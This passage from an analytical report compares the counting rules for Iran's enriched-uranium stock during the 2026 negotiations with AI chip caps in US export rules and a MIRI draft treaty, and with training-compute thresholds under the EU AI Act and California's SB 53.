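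Small errors also matter much more than they did under the cap. A 10% error by inspectors in measuring a full stock of 202.8 kg at 3.67% would have been under 3% of a bomb's worth. The same percentage error in measuring the uranium at 60% would be 44 kg, enough for one bomb.

Any new agreement would need a rule for counting uranium that inspectors have not found. If only verified material counted, Iran could lower its total by keeping inspectors out. If the whole 440.9 kg counted until inspectors had weighed it or seen proof of its destruction, Iran would have a reason to open the tunnels. The second rule is safer, but Iran might then be unable to account for all the uranium even if it cooperated fully, because some of it could be too scattered to collect. The parties would have to decide how much missing uranium they could accept. Accounting for 95% of the material would leave 22 kg, about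 half a bomb's worth, and accounting for 99% would leave about a tenth of a bomb's worth.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Iran and the United States reached a memorandum of understanding in Islamabad to halt the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. It pointed to dilution as the way to deal with the highly enriched uranium and set 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) called the memorandum flawed but welcome. It noted that the memorandum itself did not block Iran's routes to a weapon, and that materials Iran would need for a bomb had survived the strikes. The association proposed judging any final agreement partly by whether it significantly lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb.

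By that test, how far the uranium is diluted is critical. Diluting it only to 3.67% would still leave Iran with material for ten bombs. Diluting it all the way to the natural level would remove the head start, and would take about 64 tonnes of depleted uranium.

The talks did not get that far. By 12 July the two sides were exchanging strikes again, and the United States said it had hit around 140 targets in one day, according to UN News' *UN chief urges Iran and US to ‘urgently resume negotiations’* (2026).

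Harisi (2026), in *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*, cited sources who said that in September Iran had offered both to dilute the highly enriched uranium and to transfer it to a third party. Under a draft framework that Al Arabiya English obtained in late October, Iran would instead either send the uranium to an agreed third country or reduce its enrichment. The Indian news agency ANI (2026) reported that, under the draft, an independent body would check compliance before each phase and China might act as guarantor.

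Phased checks would suit material that inspectors have to find before anyone can move it. But the reported points do not cover what would happen if inspectors found less than 440.9 kg, or whether Iran would have to dig for the rest. The choice between transfer and dilution also matters more for damaged material. Iran could ship sealed cylinders once inspectors had measured them, but it would first have to collect and purify the uranium from broken ones. The 2015 deal tried to keep Iran from doing that kind of purification with its scrap.

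Iran sent its own nuclear proposal through Qatar in early November and would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands. Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) gives no details of the proposal. Within days, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that transferring the highly enriched uranium was not on Iran's agenda, according to Press TV's *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran’s agenda* (2026). On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" and had told Moscow so, RFE/RL reported. Russia, which took the 2015 shipment, had been an obvious destination.

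Rezaei's statement also covers low-enriched uranium. It contradicts the reported September offer, so either Iran's position hardened, the sources overstated the offer, or Rezaei was bargaining. His statement does not rule out diluting the uranium inside Iran, since none of it would have to leave the country.

### No new cap by December

None of the reported terms of these proposals sets a new limit on Iran's total stock. The American demand that Iran end enrichment and export what it has would amount to a limit of zero. Washington may have softened that demand in October, when Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity (Bogage, *Exclusive-In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment*, 2026). According to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), it was unclear whether he was dropping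 the demand for zero enrichment or describing a preliminary step to end the war. Reducing capacity would slow the growth of the stock but would not limit its size.

In Doha on 5 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested instead that Iran reopen the strait and Washington accept Iran's right to enrich uranium for civilian purposes, under inspection. He said the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed enrichment up to 3.75%. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* points out that the treaty sets no such figure, and he may have been thinking of the deal's 3.67%. His proposal, as reported, limits the level of enrichment but not the quantity of uranium. Nobody outside Iran knows how much remains of the six tonnes of gas Iran had enriched to between 2% and 5% before the 2025 strikes. An agreement covering only the highly enriched uranium would leave this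 material in place, and one that allowed Iran to enrich again would let it add more.

By then the fighting over the American blockade of Iran's oil exports had intensified. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in Doha that Iran was ready for war or diplomacy and that the choice was Washington's. Trump had put off a decision on further action until after 1 January. Iran's parliament was considering a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal takes three months' notice, after which the treaty would no longer require Iran to tell inspectors how much enriched uranium it has.

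## Counting AI chips under a cap

Governments have tried to ration AI chips as well as uranium. Developers train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. A government that wants to limit AI can therefore try to limit the chips, but it must decide which ones count. A chip may be running in a data center, sitting in a box, broken, built into a gaming computer, or leased from a company abroad.

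Two texts describe in detail how AI chips could be counted under a cap. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that capped how much processing power companies could export to most countries. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement that includes a register of chips. The comparisons below with Iran's uranium come from neither text.

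### A stock of computing power

A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and a country's stock of computing power is the combined speed of its chips. The number of operations the stock can perform also depends on how long it runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, the amount above which the draft bans a training run. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in under three hours.

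Chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium because they can be reused. An enrichment plant uses up its feed, but a chip that finishes one training run can start another. An uncounted 100 kg of low-enriched uranium could add at most an eighth of a bomb's worth of material, however long Iran waited, while a thousand uncounted H100s could perform 10^24 operations every 12 days. Leaving a small quantity out of the count is therefore riskier for chips than it was for uranium, at least if the owner can link the chips together.

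The two texts limit chips for different reasons. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export-control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites an intelligence assessment that AI models could support cyberattacks and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS wanted trusted companies to have the technology and others to go without it. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, and they want to stop everyone from building one. They would prefer to limit what AI models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computing resources instead.

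### Total processing performance

Chips differ in speed, so a cap needs a common unit, as the uranium cap did. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs each second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those have half as many bits, so its TPP hardly changes.

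Scher and colleagues convert chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's, so a chip with a TPP of 3,956 counts as a quarter of an H100. This unit is more informative than uranium mass was, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance.

But TPP leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 is rated at the same speed as the H100 and counts as one H100-equivalent, although it has more and faster memory, which helps with large models. When BIS eased controls on chips of this class in 2026, it also set a limit on how fast data can move in and out of memory. Scher and colleagues consider speed the most important measure, but their draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would exceed it.

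### The country caps of January 2025

The diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, had no national cap. BIS would normally refuse licenses for exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Under the rule's operative text (BIS 2025), the agency would normally approve exports to each remaining country until they reached 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse. A government that gave Washington certain assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%.

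| Limit in the diffusion rule | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One country, with assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Approved national company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS planned to measure each country's total by adding up the TPP on the licenses it issued from the start of 2025, although the rule described the cap as a limit on the "cumulative installed base". A chip therefore counted once BIS licensed it, even if it had not been installed, and it still counted if it later failed. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, so a country that already had 40,000 H100s could have ended up with almost 90,000.

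Adding up licenses was practical because BIS had the paperwork but no inspectors inside the importing countries. The total measured trade in chips rather than the number each country held. A similar rule in the 2015 deal would have ignored the tonnes of enriched uranium Iran already held and counted only what Natanz produced afterward.

### What the country caps left out

Small orders needed no license, so they did not count toward a country's cap. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way. BIS closed the most obvious loophole by treating a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer and counting shipments from all exporters together. But 30 unrelated buyers could still have imported about 51,000 H100-equivalents in a year, more than the country's three-year cap.

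Chips bought by approved companies were a larger exclusion. A company could apply to become a "validated end user" for its data centers, and if approved, its new chips counted against its own allowance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company whose chips count against the host country's cap when it buys them under ordinary licenses, but not when it buys them after approval. By 2027 one company with national approval could have had more than six times as much processing power in a country as the country's cap allowed.

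Companies based in the partner countries could get a broader approval with no fixed limit. They could place up to 25% of their total AI computing power outside the partner countries, with no more than 7% in any one of those outside countries. A company with two million H100-equivalents could therefore place up to 140,000 in one such country.

In return, approved companies had to meet security standards and report twice a year on their chips at each site, including any not yet installed. A company seeking national approval also had to explain how it would verify that chips had not left the country. One method the rule suggested was timing how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers. These conditions gave BIS much better information than it would have had about ordinary buyers. The caps therefore worked more as a reason for large companies to seek approval than as a ceiling on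 each country's computing power.

One provision for companies with national approval is harder to defend. Chips that dropped out of use through "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale" did not count toward the company's allowance. Excluding a burned-out chip makes sense, but a lost chip may have been smuggled to China, and the company could buy a replacement. Companies had to list such losses in their semiannual reports and risked their approval if they hid them, so BIS would have had some warning. A safer rule would keep a missing chip in the count until the company could show what had happened to it. By the same reasoning, the uranium that inspectors have not seen since 2025 should stay in the count until Iran accounts for it.

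The rule also exempted chips that their makers did not design or market for data centers, such as those in gaming cards. Outside the embargoed countries, the exemption applied even to cards fast enough to fall under the strictest controls. It depended on what the maker intended, not on how the buyer used the chips, so a warehouse full of linked gaming cards would not have counted. Anyone exporting such chips to China had to give BIS 25 days' notice and disclose whether the chips were going into a cluster and how powerful the whole cluster would be. BIS evidently knew that consumer chips could be combined into a powerful cluster, but it asked about this only where it was most worried.

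### What replaced the caps

The country caps never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and several US allies had objected to it. A new rule formally repealed most of it only on 19 November 2026, according to the firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

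By then Washington had tried a different kind of limit. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January let exporters apply, case by case, to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. The exporter must certify that it will ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau, in total, as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

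This limit is relative to a company's American sales. A company that ships 200,000 of a product to American customers can apply to send 100,000 to China. BIS wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States, and a ratio suits that purpose. A ratio is much less useful for preventing anyone from reaching a dangerous level of AI, because both countries' stocks can grow indefinitely. The limit also applies to each product separately and does not count the chips China already has.

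The rule of November 2026 deals with chips that a customer uses without owning or importing them. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia, for example, and the chips never enter China. BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent companies from getting around the export restrictions this way. Exporters now need a license if they know chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100-equivalents, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A later change in the data center's customers can also trigger the requirement. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

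BIS adds up the power of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator can't get under the threshold by splitting one large cluster into several nominal ones. However, a customer could rent 750 H100-equivalents from each of ten unconnected data centers and have 7,500 without any data center crossing the threshold. The customer would find it slow and difficult to train one model across all ten, but could easily run many copies of a finished model. Morrison Foerster singled out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as points for companies to raise in public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. The firm also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals are contestable.

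### The register in the MIRI draft

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with the United States and China and aim to include nearly every country. Its article on chips requires each country to put every "covered chip cluster" in a facility that inspectors can monitor, but it doesn't cap a country's total. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or a memory limit.

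Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if fast data links join them, or if they work together on a task. A pallet of 17 boxed H100s in a warehouse would therefore count, because the chips are in one place. Gaming cards could also count, since the draft's definition of an AI chip allows for hardware that someone can effectively repurpose. If each card counts as a quarter of an H100 and has 24 gigabytes of memory, 54 of them in one building would exceed the memory limit.

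Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of them to a technical body. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The country would update the register at least every 90 days, and would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

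A register works better for chips than it would have for the uranium in the pipes at Isfahan, because inspectors could only estimate how much uranium was there. Chips are separate objects, and many have serial numbers, so an inspector can compare the chips at a declared facility with a list and expect an exact match.

The draft counts broken, defective and surplus chips as working chips until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed. Owners could not destroy chips without oversight or salvage parts from them without permission. The Joint Commission did the opposite with Iran's waste. The stricter approach is reasonable for chips because a server can fail from a bad power supply or a loose cable while its chips still work, and because crushing a chip is far easier than removing uranium from sludge. Owners would lose little, since they would be giving up hardware they could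 not use.

### Small holdings and hidden chips

Holdings too small to form a covered cluster can stay off the register as long as their owners do not combine them, rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. A country also may not split a cluster to get below the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly to avoid burdening hobbyists, very few of whom own that much computing power, and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They would consider lowering it to eight.

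The draft's ban on combining chips is meant to keep this exclusion small. A thousand owners with 16 H100s each would have 16,000 between them. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for them to train a large model together easily, but better methods of training across distant sites would make this easier. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once countries have registered their clusters, so they ask only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and don't require every chip to be registered.

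Finding the chips is a bigger problem. According to the draft's commentary, data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000, and the search is expected to become quite difficult below 100. National authorities would have to look for the smaller clusters using sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with technicians. The commentary acknowledges that a government could sabotage its own search, and relies on intelligence and short-notice inspections to catch this.

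Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the world's supply. They are right about training, since ten thousand hidden H100s can complete the same training run whether the rest of the world has one million or one hundred million. Scher and colleagues are responding to critics who would register only new chips, because production is growing so fast that the existing stock will soon be a small part of the total.

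The opposite objection is that the draft is too lenient because it lets countries keep their AI chips. A country that quit the agreement would already have its data centers and could start a prohibited run almost immediately, whereas the 2015 deal was meant to give other countries about a year to respond. If countries had dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The authors accept the risk of leaving them in place to keep today's AI services available, and hope that monitoring and the threat of enforcement will be enough.

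### One country, three counts

Suppose a country has a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what the diffusion rule would have allowed a country that gave full assurances. Its companies run 85,000 H100-equivalents in data centers at home. Of these, 15,000 arrived before 2025 and 20,000 belong to an approved company. Another 10,000 are in boxes and 6,000 have failed. The country also has 80,000 gaming cards, each equivalent to a quarter of an H100. A fifth of them are in large computing halls and the rest are in people's homes. Its companies also rent 15,000 H100-equivalents abroad.

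The license count follows the diffusion rule. The register count includes what the MIRI draft would register, though the draft uses its register for monitoring and not for enforcing a national cap. The access count covers all the professional computing power that the country's companies own or rent and could use, wherever it is. All figures are in H100-equivalents.

| | Held | License count | Register count | Access count |
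|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, licensed since 2025 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Running, imported before 2025 | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Running, approved company | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Boxed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failed | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Gaming cards in computing halls | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Gaming cards in homes | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
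| Rented abroad | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Total | 136,000 | 66,000 | 105,000 | 114,000 |

The same hardware is 34% under the cap by the license count, 5% over it by the register count and 14% over it by the access count. By the license count, the country could import another 34,000 H100-equivalents, and more if BIS approved another company.

Under the register count, the country is over the cap only because of the failed chips, without which the total would be 99,000. It could comply by crushing them in front of inspectors, which would cost it almost nothing. It would also have a reason to ask for a ruling that failed chips do not count, as Iran had with the uranium in its pipes. Granting that request would be a mistake, because the country could then claim that working chips had failed, and inspectors would have to test thousands of chips to check the claim.

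Under the access count, the country could end its leases abroad to get below the cap before an inspection and sign new ones the day after. Inspectors would need to see contracts and usage records for the whole period. They would also have to prevent double counting, since the country hosting the rented chips would have them on its register too. Counting by location avoids both problems but has the same weakness as the heavy-water arrangement in Oman. The country could sell chips to a data center across the border, rent them back, and lower its total without losing any computing power.

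The MIRI draft mostly avoids this choice because inspectors would monitor how the chips in every declared facility were used, whoever rented them. That works for rented chips only if the host country has joined, so the draft would deny AI chips to countries that stay out.

The choice of counting rule makes no difference if the cap is meant to prevent a training run of 10^24 operations. Even the 4,000 H100-equivalents in gaming cards could finish one in about three days, if their owners could link them efficiently. Iran's cap was a quarter of what one bomb required, whereas a country with 100,000 H100s has thousands of times the computing power it needs to break the draft's limit within two years. The choice starts to matter for a run a thousand times larger, which at the speed Scher and colleagues assume would take 177 days on 66,000 H100-equivalents and 103 days on 114,000. A government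 that relied on the license count would overestimate its time to respond by more than two months.

### A cap that loosens every year

The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, so a 300 kg limit would have meant about the same in 2031 as in 2016. But the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year.

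At that rate, a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do after one year what would have taken 300,000 at the start. To hold it to the same level of ability, the cap would have to fall to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. By then, some home computers would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think nobody should. They would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, a proposal they admit is controversial.

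The draft allows for changes to its numbers. Its technical body could alter the size of a covered cluster at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The Joint Commission could not have tightened Iran's limit, even temporarily, without Iran's consent. Under the draft, either the United States or China could still block a lasting reduction, and each would have to decide whether to give up chips it already owned because someone had found a better way to use them.

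## Counting training runs and AI models

A limit on chips restricts what a country could train. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply instead to what a developer has trained, based on the number of arithmetic operations that went into each model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. Crossing either one brings extra duties, but neither law caps the size of a model or the number of models a company can own. Applying the thresholds still requires adding up operations, and a developer near one has as much reason as Iran had to care about what counts toward the total.

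### Estimating training compute

The models these laws cover consist of billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model, measures the error in the result and adjusts the weights slightly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most of these operations usually go into pretraining on a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes successful approaches more likely.

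The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate the figure. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed they reach on average. The other starts from the model. For many large language models it is approximately

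C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take 21 days, or 1.82 million seconds, to do this. The hardware formula gives the same total.

The guidelines accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. They count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can speed up a run without lowering its total. The American unit for chips, by contrast, weights each operation by its bit length.

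### What the EU counts

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training takes more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the European Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. It published the guidelines before the duties took effect and gave reasons for many of the rules, which the Joint Commission did not do for its ruling on waste.

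The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the guidelines give this word a broad meaning. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including every operation that adjusts the weights. If they build a model from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too. So does the compute used to make synthetic data, which is training material generated by another AI model, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, because it had to generate them all to find the best 10.

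Several things stay out of the total:

- tests of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it
- training a reward model, which scores the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning
- training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one
- generating synthetic data that anyone can access

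Excluding tests is easy to defend, since counting them would penalize developers for checking their models more thoroughly. Excluding reward models fits poorly with the general rule, because a reward model shapes what the main model learns. Public synthetic data is excluded for a practical reason, which is that developers may be unable to tell it from other public text, but a model learns the same things from the data whether or not it is public.

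### A worked total

Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model first used an older model of the same size to generate 3.75 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, and put the best tenth into the new model's training set. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so generating the data took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. An earlier pretraining run had failed after 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer discarded its weights. Reinforcement learning takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the reward model 3 × 10^23 and safety tests 2 × 10^23.

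California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The table gives each item as a percentage of the threshold so that readers can compare the rules. The California columns are for a project ten times as large.

| Use of compute | Spent | EU count | California, narrow reading | California, broad reading |
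|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Failed run, weights discarded | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private synthetic data | 15% | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Reward model | 3% | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Safety tests | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 132% | 107% | 92% | 110% |

By the EU count, the total passes 10^25 about two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning, but the developer can't wait until then to report it. The guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, and the Act gives them at most two weeks to notify the European Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold.

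Small changes would put the project on the other side of the threshold. If only the synthetic data that the developer kept counted, the total would be 9.35 × 10^24. Publishing all the data would cut the total to 9.2 × 10^24 without changing the model. The failed run probably doesn't count because only people learned from it, but if the developer had restarted from its weights, the total would have been 1.27 × 10^25. The permitted error of 30% is larger than any of these adjustments. A developer whose true total was 1.07 × 10^25 could report 8.3 × 10^24 in good faith.

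Whether the larger project crosses California's threshold depends on what counts as part of a "training run". Orrick's list does not mention synthetic data or reward models. Excluding them puts the project 8% under the threshold, and including them puts it 10% over. By the EU count, the project would total 1.07 × 10^26, more than ten times the EU threshold.

### When a changed model becomes a new one

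Developers keep changing a model after they release it. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and anything the same developer does to it afterward counts as part of the same model. The compute used for those changes is added to the model's total, so an update can push it over 10^25 floating-point operations long after its release.

A different test applies when another company modifies a model. That company becomes responsible for the modified model only if its changes significantly affect what the model can do or the risk it poses. The guidelines treat the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

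The one-third test leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Apparently neither would have to notify anyone, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used only 22% of the original amount. A series of companies could each add a little less than a third in the same way. California adds the original training and later modifications together, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so small additions can carry a model over its threshold.

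The European test also depends on what the second company knows. If it cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and that model was below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines make the company responsible after a third of 10^23 FLOP. This is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a ninetieth of what the company could use if it knew the true figure. The company therefore has a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, but the developer may not answer.

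Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, pointed out that the Act does not clearly settle whether an older model could lose this extra time if it is later modified. The guidelines take a broad view of what counts as a single model, which suggests that it would keep the extra time, at least when the original developer makes the modifications.

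### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office had relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expected to use its formal powers when talks were not enough.

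The EU also amended the Act that summer. The changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, but not a new compute threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold by itself, without amending the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so as of that April.

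### What would a stockpile of models be?

Both laws apply to each model individually. A treaty that limited each country to, say, ten models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would also need a rule for what counts as one model and who holds it.

A sensible rule would count the 200-billion-parameter model once, however many copies exist. At two bytes per weight, the model is a 400-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it requires no training, and the number of copies a country can run at once depends on its chips.

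When Iran shipped 8.4 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, its stockpile shrank by that amount, but a developer that sends a model's weights abroad still has them unless it deletes every copy. Exporting a model therefore normally increases the number of holders.

Deleting the finished weights would not be enough either. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. With a checkpoint from 95% of the way through pretraining, the same 10,000 H100s could finish pretraining in about a day and repeat the reinforcement learning in six more. With the data but no saved weights, the developer would need about 27 days. The guidelines treat stages of development as one model, which also works for a stockpile, provided that a model counts until its last checkpoint is deleted.

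Fine-tuned versions are harder to count. A popular model can have thousands of them, and counting each one would fill any quota with near-duplicates. Counting the whole family as one model would hide a version that someone had trained for cyberattacks. The one-third test would rarely separate that version from the original, because a developer can change a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

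Distillation can produce a capable model with a small compute total. Suppose a developer uses 2 trillion tokens generated by the 200-billion-parameter model to train a model a tenth of its size. Training the new model takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the text takes 8 × 10^23, so the EU count is about 1.04 × 10^24. That is about a tenth of the parent's total, even though the new model may have much of the parent's ability. Including the parent's training would bring the total to 1.17 × 10^25, over the threshold. If the same developer made both models, they might count as one under the guidelines, which list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. If another company distilled the new model, it would be counted separately and fall well below the threshold.

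Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and no government can recall them. A stockpile rule could count the model against every country, which would be accurate but would let one company use up part of every country's quota. If the rule left published models out, a country could get under its limit by publishing a model. The limit would therefore have to apply before release. The AI Act takes a step in this direction by exempting openly released models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

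Models that a company does not release would have to count, since keeping them secret does not make them less capable. The AI Act covers them only in part. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to models they never release. The guidelines on the Act include a model used internally if that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU. But the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and a laboratory's strongest model may spend months in that category.

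### Proving that weights are gone

An inspector can check that a particular device no longer contains a model. In one method, the inspector sends enough random data to fill the device's memory and then asks for all of it back. If the device returns the data correctly and had no access to outside storage, it had no room left for the model's weights.

Inspectors have no comparable test for a drive they have never seen. Missing uranium leaves a gap between what a plant produced and what inspectors can find, but secretly copying a model leaves the original complete and the records in order. A developer could destroy every declared copy in front of witnesses and still have a hidden one.

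Controls that begin before the deletion offer more assurance. If a data center has never let out more than one megabyte per second, removing 400 gigabytes over the network would take over four and a half days, and monitors might notice. Compressing the weights to four bits each would cut this to a little more than a day. Inspectors would also have to search for portable drives, and none of these measures would help with a model copied out before the controls began. The remaining protection is to monitor the chips, as the MIRI draft proposes, because a hidden copy of a large model is of little use without the hardware to run it.

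### What a fixed threshold means over time

The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, which amounts to a factor of 27 over three years. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in late 2026, and a model trained at the threshold in late 2026 would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^26 in late 2023.

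Two well-known models fit this rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, a weaker model from March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. The training compute is about six times lower for V3 after 21 months, a reduction of nearly threefold a year. One pair cannot establish a trend, and the estimate for GPT-4 is rough, but on these figures V3 falls below the threshold that GPT-4 crossed, even though V3 is the stronger model.

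Larger budgets, by contrast, push more models past the threshold. According to Bertuzzi's April report, tens of models were expected to pass it within months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also wanted it raised.

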